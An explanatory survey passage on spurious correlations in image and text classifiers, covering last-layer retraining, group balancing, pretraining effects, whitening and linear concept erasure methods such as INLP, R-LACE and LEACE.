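In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested whether group DRO learns a better representation than ERM by applying DFR to networks trained with each method. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy before DFR was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO. After DFR, it was 91.1% for ERM and 90% for group DRO.

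The same thing happened on the other datasets, which included satellite photographs and chest X-rays. Once DFR had replaced the last layer, none of the specialised methods beat ERM by more than 1 or 2 percentage points. DFR also didn't improve the best group DRO networks on the standard benchmarks. Group DRO therefore seems to work mainly by finding a good last layer, which is what DFR does after training.

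The representations also retained the spurious features. A linear classifier could predict the background from an ERM network's representation of Waterbirds images with a worst-group accuracy of about 91%.

On the X-rays, DFR often failed to improve the original network, possibly because that network already weighted its features well. On the satellite images, where the task has 62 classes and the groups are world regions, the highest worst-group accuracy after DFR was 50.6%. This was a record at the time, but with accuracy that low, the network could still be missing many useful features.

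### How much of this is pretraining?

The Waterbirds results have an awkward alternative explanation. The network may have known about birds before it saw the dataset.

Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and, without training it on Waterbirds, fitted only a last layer to balanced data. Worst-group accuracy was 88.2%. With ConvNeXt Large, a bigger network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, it was 94%, and training on Waterbirds raised this only to 94.3%. The ConvNeXt result is unsurprising because the larger ImageNet includes many of the Waterbirds species among its classes. They concluded that Waterbirds should not be a main test of feature learning.

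The results are very different when the network starts from random weights. Kirichenko and colleagues found that ERM then had 6.9% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, and DFR raised this only to 53.9%. The network had probably not learned much about birds from fewer than 5,000 training images.

CelebA is better evidence. Pretrained features alone gave 73.1%, well below the 88.3% from pretraining plus ERM. A network trained on CelebA from random weights scored 39.8% before retraining and 85.0% after, so it must have learned about hair colour from the same images that led it to rely on gender.

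Pretraining still improves the final result. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on each of Waterbirds and CelebA and found that worst-group accuracy after DFR rose roughly linearly with ordinary accuracy. Their best ConvNeXt results were 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA.

### Stacked images and perfect correlations

The stacked digits described earlier are one of the Dominoes datasets. The top half of each image is always a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half is a digit, a garment (coat or dress) or a vehicle (car or truck), depending on the version. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks on these images from random weights, so pretraining can't explain the results.

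In all three versions, when the halves agreed in 95% or 99% of training images, a network with a new last layer identified the bottom half almost as accurately as a network trained on bottom halves alone. When the halves always agreed, all the original networks scored 0% on the worst group. Retraining the last layer still worked well for digits and garments, but failed for vehicles, which are much harder to recognise than a 0 or a 1.

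The garment result needs a further correction because of a control in which Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top halves only, then fitted a new last layer to the complete images. Although these networks were trained without bottom halves, the new layer classified the bottom halves with 92.5% accuracy for digits, 92.1% for garments and 61.4% for vehicles. For garments and vehicles, this was about as good as the network trained on fully correlated images. So at 100% correlation, only the digit version (99% against the control's 92.5%) shows that the network learned something specific to the core feature. Below 100%, all three versions beat the control.

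A test with coloured digits shows a more gradual decline. It had five classes, each linked to one colour that the classifier had to ignore. When colour and class were uncorrelated, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 94.5%.

| Digits with their class's usual colour | ERM, worst group | DFR, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 77.3% |

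The core feature is much easier to recover than ERM's accuracy suggests. But when the spurious correlation is very strong, some of the core feature is missing, or at least too hard for a linear layer to use.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that this kind of suppression can happen. Their inputs are lists of $d$ values, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $-x_1x_2$, so neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ alone predicts it. A third value, $x_3$, equals the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of examples. They trained a network with one hidden layer on fresh batches of data and showed that the network learns $x_3$ first, exponentially fast.

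Once the network classifies the majority examples confidently, they contribute very little to the gradient. If the minority examples are very rare ($\lambda$ much smaller than $1/\log d$), the remaining gradient is too small for the network to learn the core feature, $x_1x_2$. Its accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, even when it has enough data that it would have learned $x_1x_2$ if $x_3$ were unrelated to the label.

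For larger $\lambda$, the evidence is simulations and a simplified calculation, not a full proof. The weights on $x_3$ grow, overshoot and shrink again, and some hidden units then pick up the core feature while others keep the spurious one. This is ideal for last-layer retraining, because the new layer can give zero weight to the spurious units. The theorem doesn't give the boundary between suppressing and learning the core feature in a real network. In one simulation with $d = 100$, the core feature was still suppressed when 10% of examples broke the link, while in Dominoes 1% was enough for the network to learn it.

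### When the core features are noisier

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) showed in *Freeze then Train* that a moderate correlation isn't enough either, because the result also depends on which features predict the label more reliably in training.

In their model, the label is a number $y = u + \epsilon_{core}$, where $u$ is the part that the core features determine. During training, the spurious features point to $y$ with an error $\epsilon_{spu}$. At test time they consist of this error alone. Write $\eta_{core}^2$ and $\eta_{spu}^2$ for the variances of the two errors. The best predictor on the training distribution puts a share

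$$\alpha = \frac{\eta_{spu}^2}{\eta_{core}^2 + \eta_{spu}^2}$$

of its weight on the core features and the rest on the spurious ones.

Suppose the network has learned only this one mixture as its representation. A new last layer can rescale the mixture but can't take it apart. To recover $u$ at test time, it must multiply by $1/\alpha$, which also multiplies the leftover spurious noise. The total squared error is then

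$$1 + \frac{\eta_{core}^2}{\eta_{spu}^2}$$

times the best possible. If the core noise has half the standard deviation of the spurious noise, this factor is 1.25. If it has twice the standard deviation, the factor is 5.

Ye and colleagues proved that the same factor is an upper limit for two-layer linear networks with several features, after long enough training, if the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise. They also proved that if the core noise is larger, the error has a lower limit that can grow with the same ratio.

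They then tested the idea on real networks by flipping labels. On standard Waterbirds, the bird always matches the label and the background disagrees with it 5% of the time, so the condition holds by a wide margin. They compared retraining the last layer of a pretrained network before ERM with retraining it after ERM. With no flipped labels, ERM improved worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points. With 6% flipped, ERM lowered it, and with 10% flipped, ERM lowered it by 5.5 points. On a version of Dominoes with photographs as the core feature, the effect of ERM ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12.

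CelebA doesn't fit the threshold so neatly. Its spurious noise was 6% in this experiment, but ERM still helped by half a point when the core noise was 10%. The damage on Waterbirds was also limited, since retraining after ERM still gave 87.6% at the highest noise level. (Ye and colleagues defined groups by background alone, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.)

Their remedy, Freeze then Train, extracts some features without using the labels, freezes them, and trains the rest with ERM. This raised the 87.6% to 92.4%. Using only the label-free features gave 93.1%, which supports the claim that noisy labels had removed useful information from the representation.

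### Features that mix the bird and the background

Even when a network retains both kinds of feature, it may not represent them in separate units. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases had a coloured patch on the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. To get all four groups for retraining and testing, they pasted patches onto some malignant images.

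| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that DFR raised accuracy on the group that was worst under ERM from 64.4% to 85.8%. But after DFR the worst group is benign lesions without a patch, so worst-group accuracy in the usual sense rose only to 77.7%. The 98.6% accuracy on malignant images with patches may also be inflated, because only malignant images have pasted patches and signs of the pasting could reveal the label.

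Le and colleagues then looked at which parts of the image activated individual units. Some units responded only to the patch, and DFR gave these zero weight. Others responded only to the lesion. A third kind responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise, and DFR kept some of these. The evidence is a few heat maps judged by eye, and the researchers warn that such maps may be inaccurate.

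*Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) gives a reason to expect mixed units in image networks. Before the last layer, a convolutional network has a grid of activations for each unit, with one activation per location in the image. The bird and the background appear at different locations, so they are still separate in the grid. The network then averages each unit over all locations, which combines the two into one number. According to this analysis, DFR can't eliminate reliance on spurious features because it receives only the averages.

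However, a linear layer can sometimes separate features that individual units mix. If one unit measures "bird plus water" and another measures "bird minus water", their sum measures the bird alone. Separation is impossible only if no combination of units cancels the background and keeps the bird. The unit that switches from lesion to patch is harder to deal with, because the patch changes how it responds to the lesion. Inspecting units one at a time can't show how common this problem is, because separation depends on combinations of units.

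### Information lost before the last layer, or missed by it

Features missing from the last layer's inputs may still be present in earlier layers. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) collected features from every layer, used balanced data to select the most useful ones, and fitted a linear classifier to those. Worst-group accuracy was higher than with DFR on CelebA (88.6% vs. 86.0%) and on HAM10000, another set of skin-lesion images (69.7% vs. 67.3%), but lower on Waterbirds (90.9% vs. 92.8%).

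The final layers of a network seem to discard a little useful information about faces. The gain on HAM10000 is about as large as the variation between training runs, and most of the selected features came from late layers.

Retraining can also fail when the core features are present, because the regression itself prefers some directions to others. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, analysed this for logistic regression with an $\ell_2$ penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights. Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the representation along its $k$-th principal direction, and let $v_k$ measure how strongly the classifier's output depends on that direction. The penalty then equals

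$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

If the background direction has 25 times the variance of the bird direction, the penalty for the same dependence on the bird is 25 times as large. Whitening the representation, which gives every direction the same variance and removes the correlations between them, eliminates this bias toward the background. Rescaling each unit separately, as DFR does, isn't enough when units are correlated. Holstege and colleagues found that whitening can improve DFR as well as ordinary linear classifiers. A disappointing DFR result is therefore only a lower limit on what a linear layer could achieve.

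### Texture, shape and unseen domains

The benchmarks above have a few known groups, but Kirichenko and colleagues also studied a broader problem. ImageNet networks tend to classify objects by texture, while people mostly use shape. Shape bias is how often a classifier follows the shape in images where shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

A standard ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 21.4%. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on stylized images, in which an artistic filter replaces the original texture, and this raised the figure to 34.0%. Training the whole network on the same images gave 81.4%. The frozen representation evidently contained some unused information about shape, but much less than a network can learn when texture is no help. (With a mixture of ordinary and stylized images the gap nearly disappears, at 30.6% for the last layer and 34.7%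 for the whole network.)

Domain generalization is harder still, because the test data come from an environment absent from training. For example, a network might learn from photographs and paintings, then have to classify sketches. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, who had earlier proved the theorem about the number of environments, asked in *Domain-Adjusted Regression* (2022) whether failures here come from the features or from the last layer. They trained a ResNet-50 with ERM on the training domains, froze it, and fitted a new last layer using data from all domains, including examples from the test domain that weren't used for testing. They called this "cheating", since a real user wouldn't have those examples.

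The last layer trained with unfair access beat the best existing methods by around 10 to 15 percentage points. It usually did about as well as a whole network trained with the same access, although it did about 5 points worse on a few domains. Pretrained features were not good enough without ERM on the training domains, so this result, unlike the one on Waterbirds, can't be attributed to pretraining.

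This suggests that a good linear classifier on the ERM representation exists even for a new environment, which is encouraging for invariance learning, but it doesn't show how to find that classifier without data from the new environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed DARE, which whitens the features of each training domain separately and requires that a domain's average features have no effect on the prediction. They proved that, under their model, DARE has the lowest possible worst-case error over test environments that may differ arbitrarily along directions in which the training domains already vary, but only a little along new ones. The limit on new directions is an assumption about the world that can fail even when the features are good.

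### Larger models

Most of these experiments used ResNet-50 and BERT, and the later ones often did too. Hill and colleagues used both in 2025. The ConvNeXt results suggest that better pretraining makes core features easier to recover, but those networks are also small by current standards.

Larger models still rely on spurious features. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, were 31 to 50 percentage points less accurate on images with a misleading attribute than on images without one. Prompting them differently did not help, but fine-tuning on many kinds of spurious correlation improved accuracy on kinds absent from the fine-tuning data. These results are consistent with the idea that the models have the right features and misuse them, but testing it would require training a linear classifier on the models' frozen representations.

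In the networks researchers have tested this way, a linear classifier can often recover the core features even when the original classifier ignores them. The best evidence comes from CelebA, from Dominoes and coloured-digit images with imperfect spurious correlations, and from domain generalization, because pretraining alone can't explain these results. All of this evidence concerns the core features. It doesn't show how many dimensions the background occupies, since a good last layer could exist whether that number is one or several hundred.

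## Does successful last-layer retraining show that spurious features are few?

Successful last-layer retraining does not show that spurious features are few, because with enough balanced data it would stop a network from relying on the background even if the background occupied many dimensions of the representation. The spurious features in Waterbirds and CelebA may still occupy only a few dimensions.

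### The case for the inference

Some of the best evidence comes from Kirichenko and colleagues, who retrained progressively more of the network on balanced held-out data. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Layers retrained from scratch | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Last two layers | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| Last block | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| All layers | 35.6% | 77.8% |

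Retraining the deeper layers doesn't help, although it ought to if the background were entangled with the bird throughout the network. The last layers that performed well were sparse. The $\ell_1$ penalty raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 86.0% to 88.3%, and the gain on Waterbirds was larger. About 500 balanced images were enough on Waterbirds, which seems unlikely if the layer had to cancel thousands of spurious features one by one.

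Nearly all of a representation's variance can also lie in a few directions. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, fine-tuned one ResNet-34 to recognise straight hair in CelebA and another to tell airplanes from trucks. Three principal directions held 99% of the variance in the first model's representation, and two held 99% in the second's.

All of this evidence has other explanations. Retraining more layers means fitting far more weights to the same few hundred images, so the decline in the table could be due to overfitting. The few non-zero weights in a sparse solution are on the features that the classifier keeps, so they show that a few units are enough to recognise the bird. The units with zero weight might encode no signs of water or 2,000 different ones.

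The variance count covers all the variation in the representation, much of which probably reflects the label. Stromberg and colleagues studied unequal class sizes rather than spurious attributes. A linear classifier can also predict an attribute from a direction with very little variance, if the noise along it is even smaller.

Geometry alone implies only that, if a retrained last layer is perfect, a 2,048-dimensional representation has at most 2,047 independent spurious directions. The background has no effect on a two-class score if the weight vector is perpendicular to every direction along which the background moves the representation, and in 2,048 dimensions a weight vector can be perpendicular to 2,047 independent directions.

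### Why balancing works for any number of features

The argument below is an original derivation, not a result from the literature. Let $y$ be the label, $a$ the spurious attribute, $c$ the core features and $s = (s_1, \dots, s_k)$ the spurious features. Assume that, in the balanced data:

1. $a$ is independent of $y$, which is what balancing achieves.
2. $s$ depends on $y$ only through $a$, so $P(s \mid a, y) = P(s \mid a)$.
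3. $c$ and $s$ are independent given $y$.

The first two assumptions give

$$P(s \mid y) = \sum_a P(s \mid a)\,P(a \mid y) = \sum_a P(s \mid a)\,P(a) = P(s).$$

By Bayes' rule and the third assumption, the log-odds of the label are then

$$\log\frac{P(y=+1 \mid c, s)}{P(y=-1 \mid c, s)} = \log\frac{P(y=+1)}{P(y=-1)} + \log\frac{P(c \mid y=+1)}{P(c \mid y=-1)} + \underbrace{\log\frac{P(s \mid y=+1)}{P(s \mid y=-1)}}_{=\,0}.$$

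In the unbalanced training data, the last term isn't zero. Balancing removes it for all $k$ spurious features at once, because all of them are linked to the label only through $a$. The best predictor then ignores every spurious feature, whether $k$ is 1 or 1,000.

The conclusion also holds for a linear last layer, even though the true log-odds may not be linear. The three assumptions make $s$ independent of $c$ and $y$ jointly. For a convex loss such as the logistic loss, Jensen's inequality then implies that replacing $v \cdot s$ with its mean in any linear classifier $u \cdot c + v \cdot s + b$ does not increase the expected loss. So some best linear classifier gives zero weight to all the spurious features. If the network's units are linear mixtures of $c$ and $s$, the last layer can still implement this classifier as long as a linear map can undo the mixing.

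The assumptions can fail. Waterbirds fits the second one well, because its creators pasted birds onto backgrounds, but CelebA may not. Blond men in CelebA might differ from other men in age or lighting, so a feature that reveals gender could also carry some information about hair colour within each gender.

The third assumption fails if something like image brightness affects both kinds of feature. Suppose $c = y + n$ and $s = a + n$, where the shared noise $n$ has variance 1. The best least-squares predictor of $y$ on balanced data is $\tfrac{2}{3}c - \tfrac{1}{3}s$, which uses the spurious feature to cancel part of the noise. Both failures depend on how the features are related, and either can occur with a single spurious feature.

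Balancing the data on one attribute may also leave the label correlated with another, unlabelled attribute. Worst-group accuracy on the original groups might not reveal this correlation.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, proved a related result that doesn't require balancing. Their inputs have $d$ core numbers and $d$ spurious ones, and the label is a linear function of the core numbers plus independent noise. To measure reliance on the spurious part, they replace an input's core part with one from an unrelated example and compute the covariance between the model's output and the original label. For least squares without a penalty, this covariance averages exactly zero over the label noise for every $d$, provided the solution is unique, which requires at least $2d$ examples.

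### How the number affects the data required

In a finite balanced sample, features unrelated to the label still correlate with it by chance, and a classifier will fit some of those correlations. More such features mean more chance correlations, so the number of spurious directions affects how many balanced examples retraining requires.

A theorem of Stromberg and colleagues gives the size of the effect for least squares. Two equally common classes have means at distance $m$ on either side of the origin in $d$ dimensions, with unit noise in every direction. If $d$ and the number of examples $n$ both grow while $\delta = d/n$ stays fixed below 1, test accuracy approaches

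$$F\!\left(\frac{m^2\sqrt{1-\delta}}{\sqrt{m^2+\delta}}\right),$$

where $F$ is the standard normal distribution function. All but one of the $d$ directions are useless for predicting the label, which is also true of spurious directions in balanced data under the assumptions above.

With $m = 2$, the best possible accuracy is 97.7%. Reaching 95% requires $\delta$ to be about 0.28 or less, which means at least 3.6 or so examples per direction. That is roughly 360 examples for 100 directions and 7,400 for 2,048. The number of directions includes every useless one, even those unrelated to the background.

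The 500 images used for Waterbirds don't rule out thousands of useless directions, because some simple methods need much less data than those figures suggest. One such method weights each feature by the average of its product with the label. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, its accuracy is about $F(m^2/\sqrt{m^2+\delta})$, even when $\delta$ exceeds 1. With 2,048 directions and 500 examples, this gives 92%, not far below the 97.7% ceiling.

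The $\ell_1$ penalty reduces the requirement further. By standard results on sparse regression, the number of examples needed is roughly proportional to the number of features the classifier must *use* times the logarithm of the total number of features. Going from 100 features to 2,048 raises the requirement by about two thirds, compared with a factor of 20 for least squares. This reduction requires that a few units carry most of the core information and aren't too strongly correlated with the others. The sparse Waterbirds solutions are therefore better evidence about the core features than about the spurious ones.

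Poor performance isn't evidence of many spurious dimensions either. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) tests IRM on coloured digits, where colour is the only designated spurious attribute. With 500 training examples, IRM reached 72% accuracy on shifted data, compared with 82% for a reference classifier that used grey images. With 2,000 examples, the figures were 91% and 93%, so the gap shrank from 10 points to 2 with the same single spurious attribute.

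The same paper describes the spurious signals in Waterbirds, CelebA and coloured digits as low-dimensional and strongly shifting, and contrasts them with the subtler, high-dimensional shifts in domain-generalization data. It offers this contrast as an interpretation of why some methods do well on these benchmarks. The interpretation is plausible, but retraining scores can't support it, so it needs measurements of the representations.

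### Neural collapse or group balance?

In the derivation, retraining helps only because the held-out data are balanced, but it might also help for another reason. LaBonte and colleagues reported in 2023 that retraining improved worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. Hill and colleagues later tested two explanations.

The first combines two known effects. Under *neural collapse*, the representations of training examples shrink towards the average of their class, and majority groups dominate that average. Held-out examples don't collapse, so the representations used to fit the new layer represent the minority groups more accurately. Gradient descent on the logistic loss would then push the layer towards the *maximum-margin classifier*, which keeps the closest examples as far as possible from the decision boundary. This classifier might treat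 the groups more equally.

To check for collapse, Hill and colleagues measured

$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within classes, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance between class means and $\dagger$ denotes the pseudo-inverse. This quantity goes to zero under collapse. It fell during the first few epochs on all four standard benchmarks, then stayed roughly constant, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

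The margin half of the explanation was no better supported. A group's smallest margin on held-out data predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53. Even after ten times the usual number of steps, the retrained layer was still some distance from the maximum-margin classifier.

Hill and colleagues tested the second explanation, group balance, by varying the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the classes balanced and the amount of data fixed. To make the comparison fair, they gave the ordinary ERM network the held-out examples as extra training data. Retraining improved significantly on ERM only when its data were more balanced than the ERM data, and did worse when its data were less balanced.

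Retraining one layer and training the whole network gave similar worst-group accuracy at matched group ratios. The correlation between the two across ratios averaged 0.93 on Waterbirds and above 0.99 on CivilComments, but was weaker on CelebA (0.74) and MultiNLI (0.80). With only five ratios, two rising curves will correlate strongly even if they differ in detail, so the direct comparisons of retraining with ERM are more convincing. The main findings also held on Waterbirds and CelebA for a small Swin Transformer, a different kind of image network.

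This experiment shows that the success of DFR doesn't measure the number of spurious directions in a representation. That number is fixed once the representation is frozen, but the new layer can perform much better or worse depending on the group ratio in the held-out data.

### Balancing groups without group labels

If balance is what matters, methods that don't use group labels for retraining need another way to get it. *Class-balanced retraining* gives each label equal weight but doesn't change the proportions of the groups within a label. It does change each group's share of the whole dataset. In CelebA, only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Cutting the larger class to the size of the blond class raises their share from 0.9% to 2.9%, but blond women still outnumber them by more than 16 to 1.

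Hill and colleagues also attribute the reported successes of class-balanced retraining partly to the experimental set-ups. On Waterbirds, retraining used part of the official validation set, where backgrounds are already balanced within each type of bird. On CelebA and CivilComments, a poor method of class balancing had weakened the ERM network used for comparison, which left more room for improvement. When they retrained on equally unbalanced data without class balancing, performance either showed no clear difference or got worse. On MultiNLI, whose classes are balanced from the start, ERM performed better than every version of retraining they tried.

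*Automatic feature reweighting* (AFR) uses the ERM network's mistakes in place of group labels. It fits the last layer to held-out data in which example $i$ has a weight proportional to

$$\beta_{y_i}\exp(-\gamma\,\hat p_i),$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the ERM network gave to the correct label, $\beta_{y_i}$ corrects for class size and $\gamma$ is a constant to tune. With $\gamma = 4$, an example whose correct label got a probability of 0.1 counts about 35 times as much as one at 0.99. The network's mistakes come disproportionately from minority groups, so these weights make the groups more equal. Setting $\gamma = 0$ turns the method back into class-balanced retraining.

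### The size of spurious features

The *size* of spurious features also affects how much a classifier relies on them, and it is easy to confuse with their number. The maximum-margin classifier shows why. Suppose the core feature equals $y$ and the spurious feature equals $\gamma y$ in every training example, where $\gamma$ now stands for the size of the spurious feature. The classifier uses the smallest weights that give every example a margin of 1:

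$$\min_{w_c, w_s}\ w_c^2 + w_s^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_c + \gamma w_s \ge 1.$$

The solution is $w_c = 1/(1+\gamma^2)$ and $w_s = \gamma/(1+\gamma^2)$, so the spurious feature supplies a fraction $\gamma^2/(1+\gamma^2)$ of the score, or 96% when $\gamma = 5$. Both features predict the label perfectly, but a smaller weight on the larger feature produces the same score.

If 25 spurious features of size 1 replace the large feature, together they also supply 96% of the score, because only the sum of the squared sizes matters. We therefore can't tell from heavy reliance on the background whether there is one large spurious feature or many small ones. In these training data, the 25 features vary together along a single direction with variance 25, but they could vary separately in a new environment.

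Holstege and colleagues describe the same preference in terms of variance. Among classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1, the maximum-margin classifier minimizes $\sum_k v_k^2/\lambda_k$, the same sum over principal directions that the $\ell_2$ penalty adds to logistic regression. It therefore also tends to favour directions with a large variance $\lambda_k$, and whitening removes this preference too. Hill and colleagues found that retrained layers don't reach the maximum margin in practice, but this account can still hold because the $\ell_2$ penalty creates the same preference even when they don't.

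Their synthetic experiment has one core feature, one spurious feature five times as large and about 2,000 noise features, with 1,000 training examples. The spurious attribute agrees with the label 90% of the time. An ordinary linear classifier relies heavily on the spurious feature and uses the noise to memorise the remaining 10%. Their theorem implies that after whitening, the spurious attribute affects the output only about 2% as much as the core feature, however large the spurious feature was originally. There is only one spurious feature in both cases, so the difference is due to its size alone.

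On real data, Holstege and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the representations of fine-tuned networks, balancing the classes but not the groups. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over rescaling each unit separately. Accuracy also improved significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI, even though whitening moved the classifier towards directions of smaller variance there too. The reason may be that negation words do not correspond to large-variance directions, or that the task needs them.

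Adding whitening to DFR and AFR improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but not significantly on the other two datasets. This is roughly what the balanced-data argument predicts. Spurious features no longer predict the label once the data are balanced, so their size matters mainly because the sample is small.

Bombari and Mondelli separated the total size of the spurious part from its concentration. They whitened the backgrounds in photographs of boats and trucks to varying degrees, then fitted a linear model with an $\ell_2$ penalty. The model relied more on the background when a larger share of the background's variance lay along its largest direction. So spreading the same total variance over more directions can reduce a classifier's reliance on the spurious part.

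Heavy reliance is thus some evidence for at least one strong spurious direction, which is probably the best support that results of this kind can give to the low-dimensional view. But many weaker directions could carry the same attribute, and a classifier might start to use them if someone removed the strongest.

### The labels that balancing needs

To build a balanced set for DFR, someone must first decide that the background is the spurious attribute, then label the background of every held-out image that might go into the set. Invariance learning is supposed to avoid this, because it requires a label for the environment each example came from but no description of what differs between the environments.

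AFR doesn't need group labels to fit the last layer, but Holstege and colleagues still used them to choose $\gamma$ and the strength of the penalty. Kumar's method in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) uses no group labels. It applies a fixed perturbation to each training input and checks whether the trained network's prediction changes. Predictions change far more often for examples that break the spurious correlation, probably because the network has memorised those examples individually. Using these changes to rebalance training raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when Kumar used the true group labels.

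An attribute label is much more informative than an environment label. Balancing the data on the background breaks the class label's link with every feature that follows the background, however many there are. With environment labels, the learner knows only which examples came from the same source, and must infer which directions to ignore from the differences between sources. DFR skips that inference, so its success doesn't show how many environments the inference would require.

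## How many linear directions carry a spurious attribute?

By the usual measure, an attribute with two values, such as a land or water background, needs only one direction. This follows from the number of values, so it holds for any network and even for raw pixels. Studies that look for the spurious features themselves report anywhere from a single weight to hundreds of units, but they count different things.

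### Removing one classifier at a time

Researchers use linear concept erasure to measure how many linear directions carry an attribute. This technique edits a representation until no linear classifier can predict the attribute. The number of directions removed is only an upper limit, because a method may remove more than necessary.

Ravfogel and other researchers introduced one such method, *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), in 2020. It has three steps:

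1. Train a linear classifier with weight vector $\theta$ to predict the attribute.
2. Remove the direction $\theta$ from every representation, replacing $x$ with $x - \theta\,(\theta \cdot x)/(\theta \cdot \theta)$.
3. Repeat on the edited representations until a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common value.

INLP often removes many directions. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) applied it to GloVe word vectors to remove information about whether a word leaned male or female. A linear classifier predicted this attribute perfectly at first and was still above chance after INLP had removed 20 directions. For gender in short biographies encoded by BERT, INLP had to remove about 100. The 2020 work had suggested that gender occupies many directions, because many perpendicular classifiers could each predict it.

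A linear classifier's weight vector for an attribute usually points in a different direction from the shift in the representation when the attribute changes. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two class means and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the representation. The least-squares weight vector is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, because a good classifier gives less weight to noisy features. INLP therefore removes the direction $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, even though the class means differ along $\delta$.

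Suppose two equally common classes have means $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, with independent normal noise of variance 1 in the first coordinate and 4 in the second. The best classifier weights the coordinates 4 to 1 and is right 87% of the time. INLP removes the direction $(4, 1)$, which leaves the direction $(1, -4)$. The class means still differ along that direction, so a new classifier is right 65% of the time, and INLP removes it too, leaving no dimensions. Removing only $(1, 1)$ would have been enough, because both classes have the same distribution along the remaining direction, $(1, -1)$.

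By the same algebra, after $t$ steps with least squares the removed directions span the vectors $\Sigma^{-1}\delta, \Sigma^{-2}\delta, \dots, \Sigma^{-t}\delta$, and INLP stops once that span contains $\delta$. The number of steps equals the number of distinct variances among the principal directions along which the classes differ. In a real representation nearly all the variances differ, so with unlimited data INLP could remove almost everything. In practice it stops when the remaining signal is too weak to detect, so the number of directions it removes depends on the noise and the sample size as well as on the attribute.

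### Removing the direction that hurts the classifier most

R-LACE, the alternative that Ravfogel and colleagues proposed, searches for the directions whose removal does the most damage to the best possible classifier. If $a_n$ is the attribute of example $n$ and $\mathcal{P}_k$ is the set of projections that remove $k$ directions, the problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_k}\ \sum_n \ell\big(a_n,\ \theta \cdot P x_n\big).$$

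The user chooses $k$ in advance. R-LACE alternates between a gradient step that improves the classifier $\theta$ and one that changes $P$ to make the classifier worse. The search is difficult because projections don't form a convex set, so R-LACE also allows weighted mixtures of projections. For least squares, no search is necessary because the best single direction to remove is the covariance between the representation and the attribute, which points along $\delta$ when the attribute is binary.

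On the GloVe vectors, removing one direction with R-LACE reduced the classifier's accuracy to almost 50%. The table gives the results for the biographies, where the main task was predicting a person's profession from frozen BERT representations.

| Directions removed | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| 1, with R-LACE | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| 1, with INLP | 99.0% | 79.1% |
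| 100, with INLP | 53.2% | 71.9% |

Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time, so R-LACE removed everything a linear classifier could use, while barely hurting performance on the main task. (Non-linear classifiers could still predict gender from the edited GloVe vectors with over 90% accuracy.) INLP needed 100 directions to do the same, and its performance on predicting professions fell by 7 points.

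Ravfogel and colleagues also applied R-LACE to six attributes of CelebA faces, including glasses, moustaches and hats. They shrank the photographs to 2,500 grey pixels and worked on the pixels directly. One direction was enough for each attribute. Since they used no network, this result can't be due to the way networks store attributes.

### Why K values need at most K − 1 directions

A theorem in *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure, 2023) explains these results. For an attribute with $K$ values, a linear classifier trained with a convex loss can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the representation has the same mean for all $K$ values.

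One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that replacing every example with its class mean never increases a linear classifier's loss if the loss is convex. If the class means are equal, the classifier then gives every example the same output, so always predicting that output does at least as well as the original classifier.

The other half can use logistic regression. For a binary attribute, let $p$ be the share of examples with the first value. At the best constant guess, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is $-p(1-p)\,\delta$. If $\delta$ is nonzero, a small step along $\delta$ lowers the loss, so the constant guess isn't optimal.

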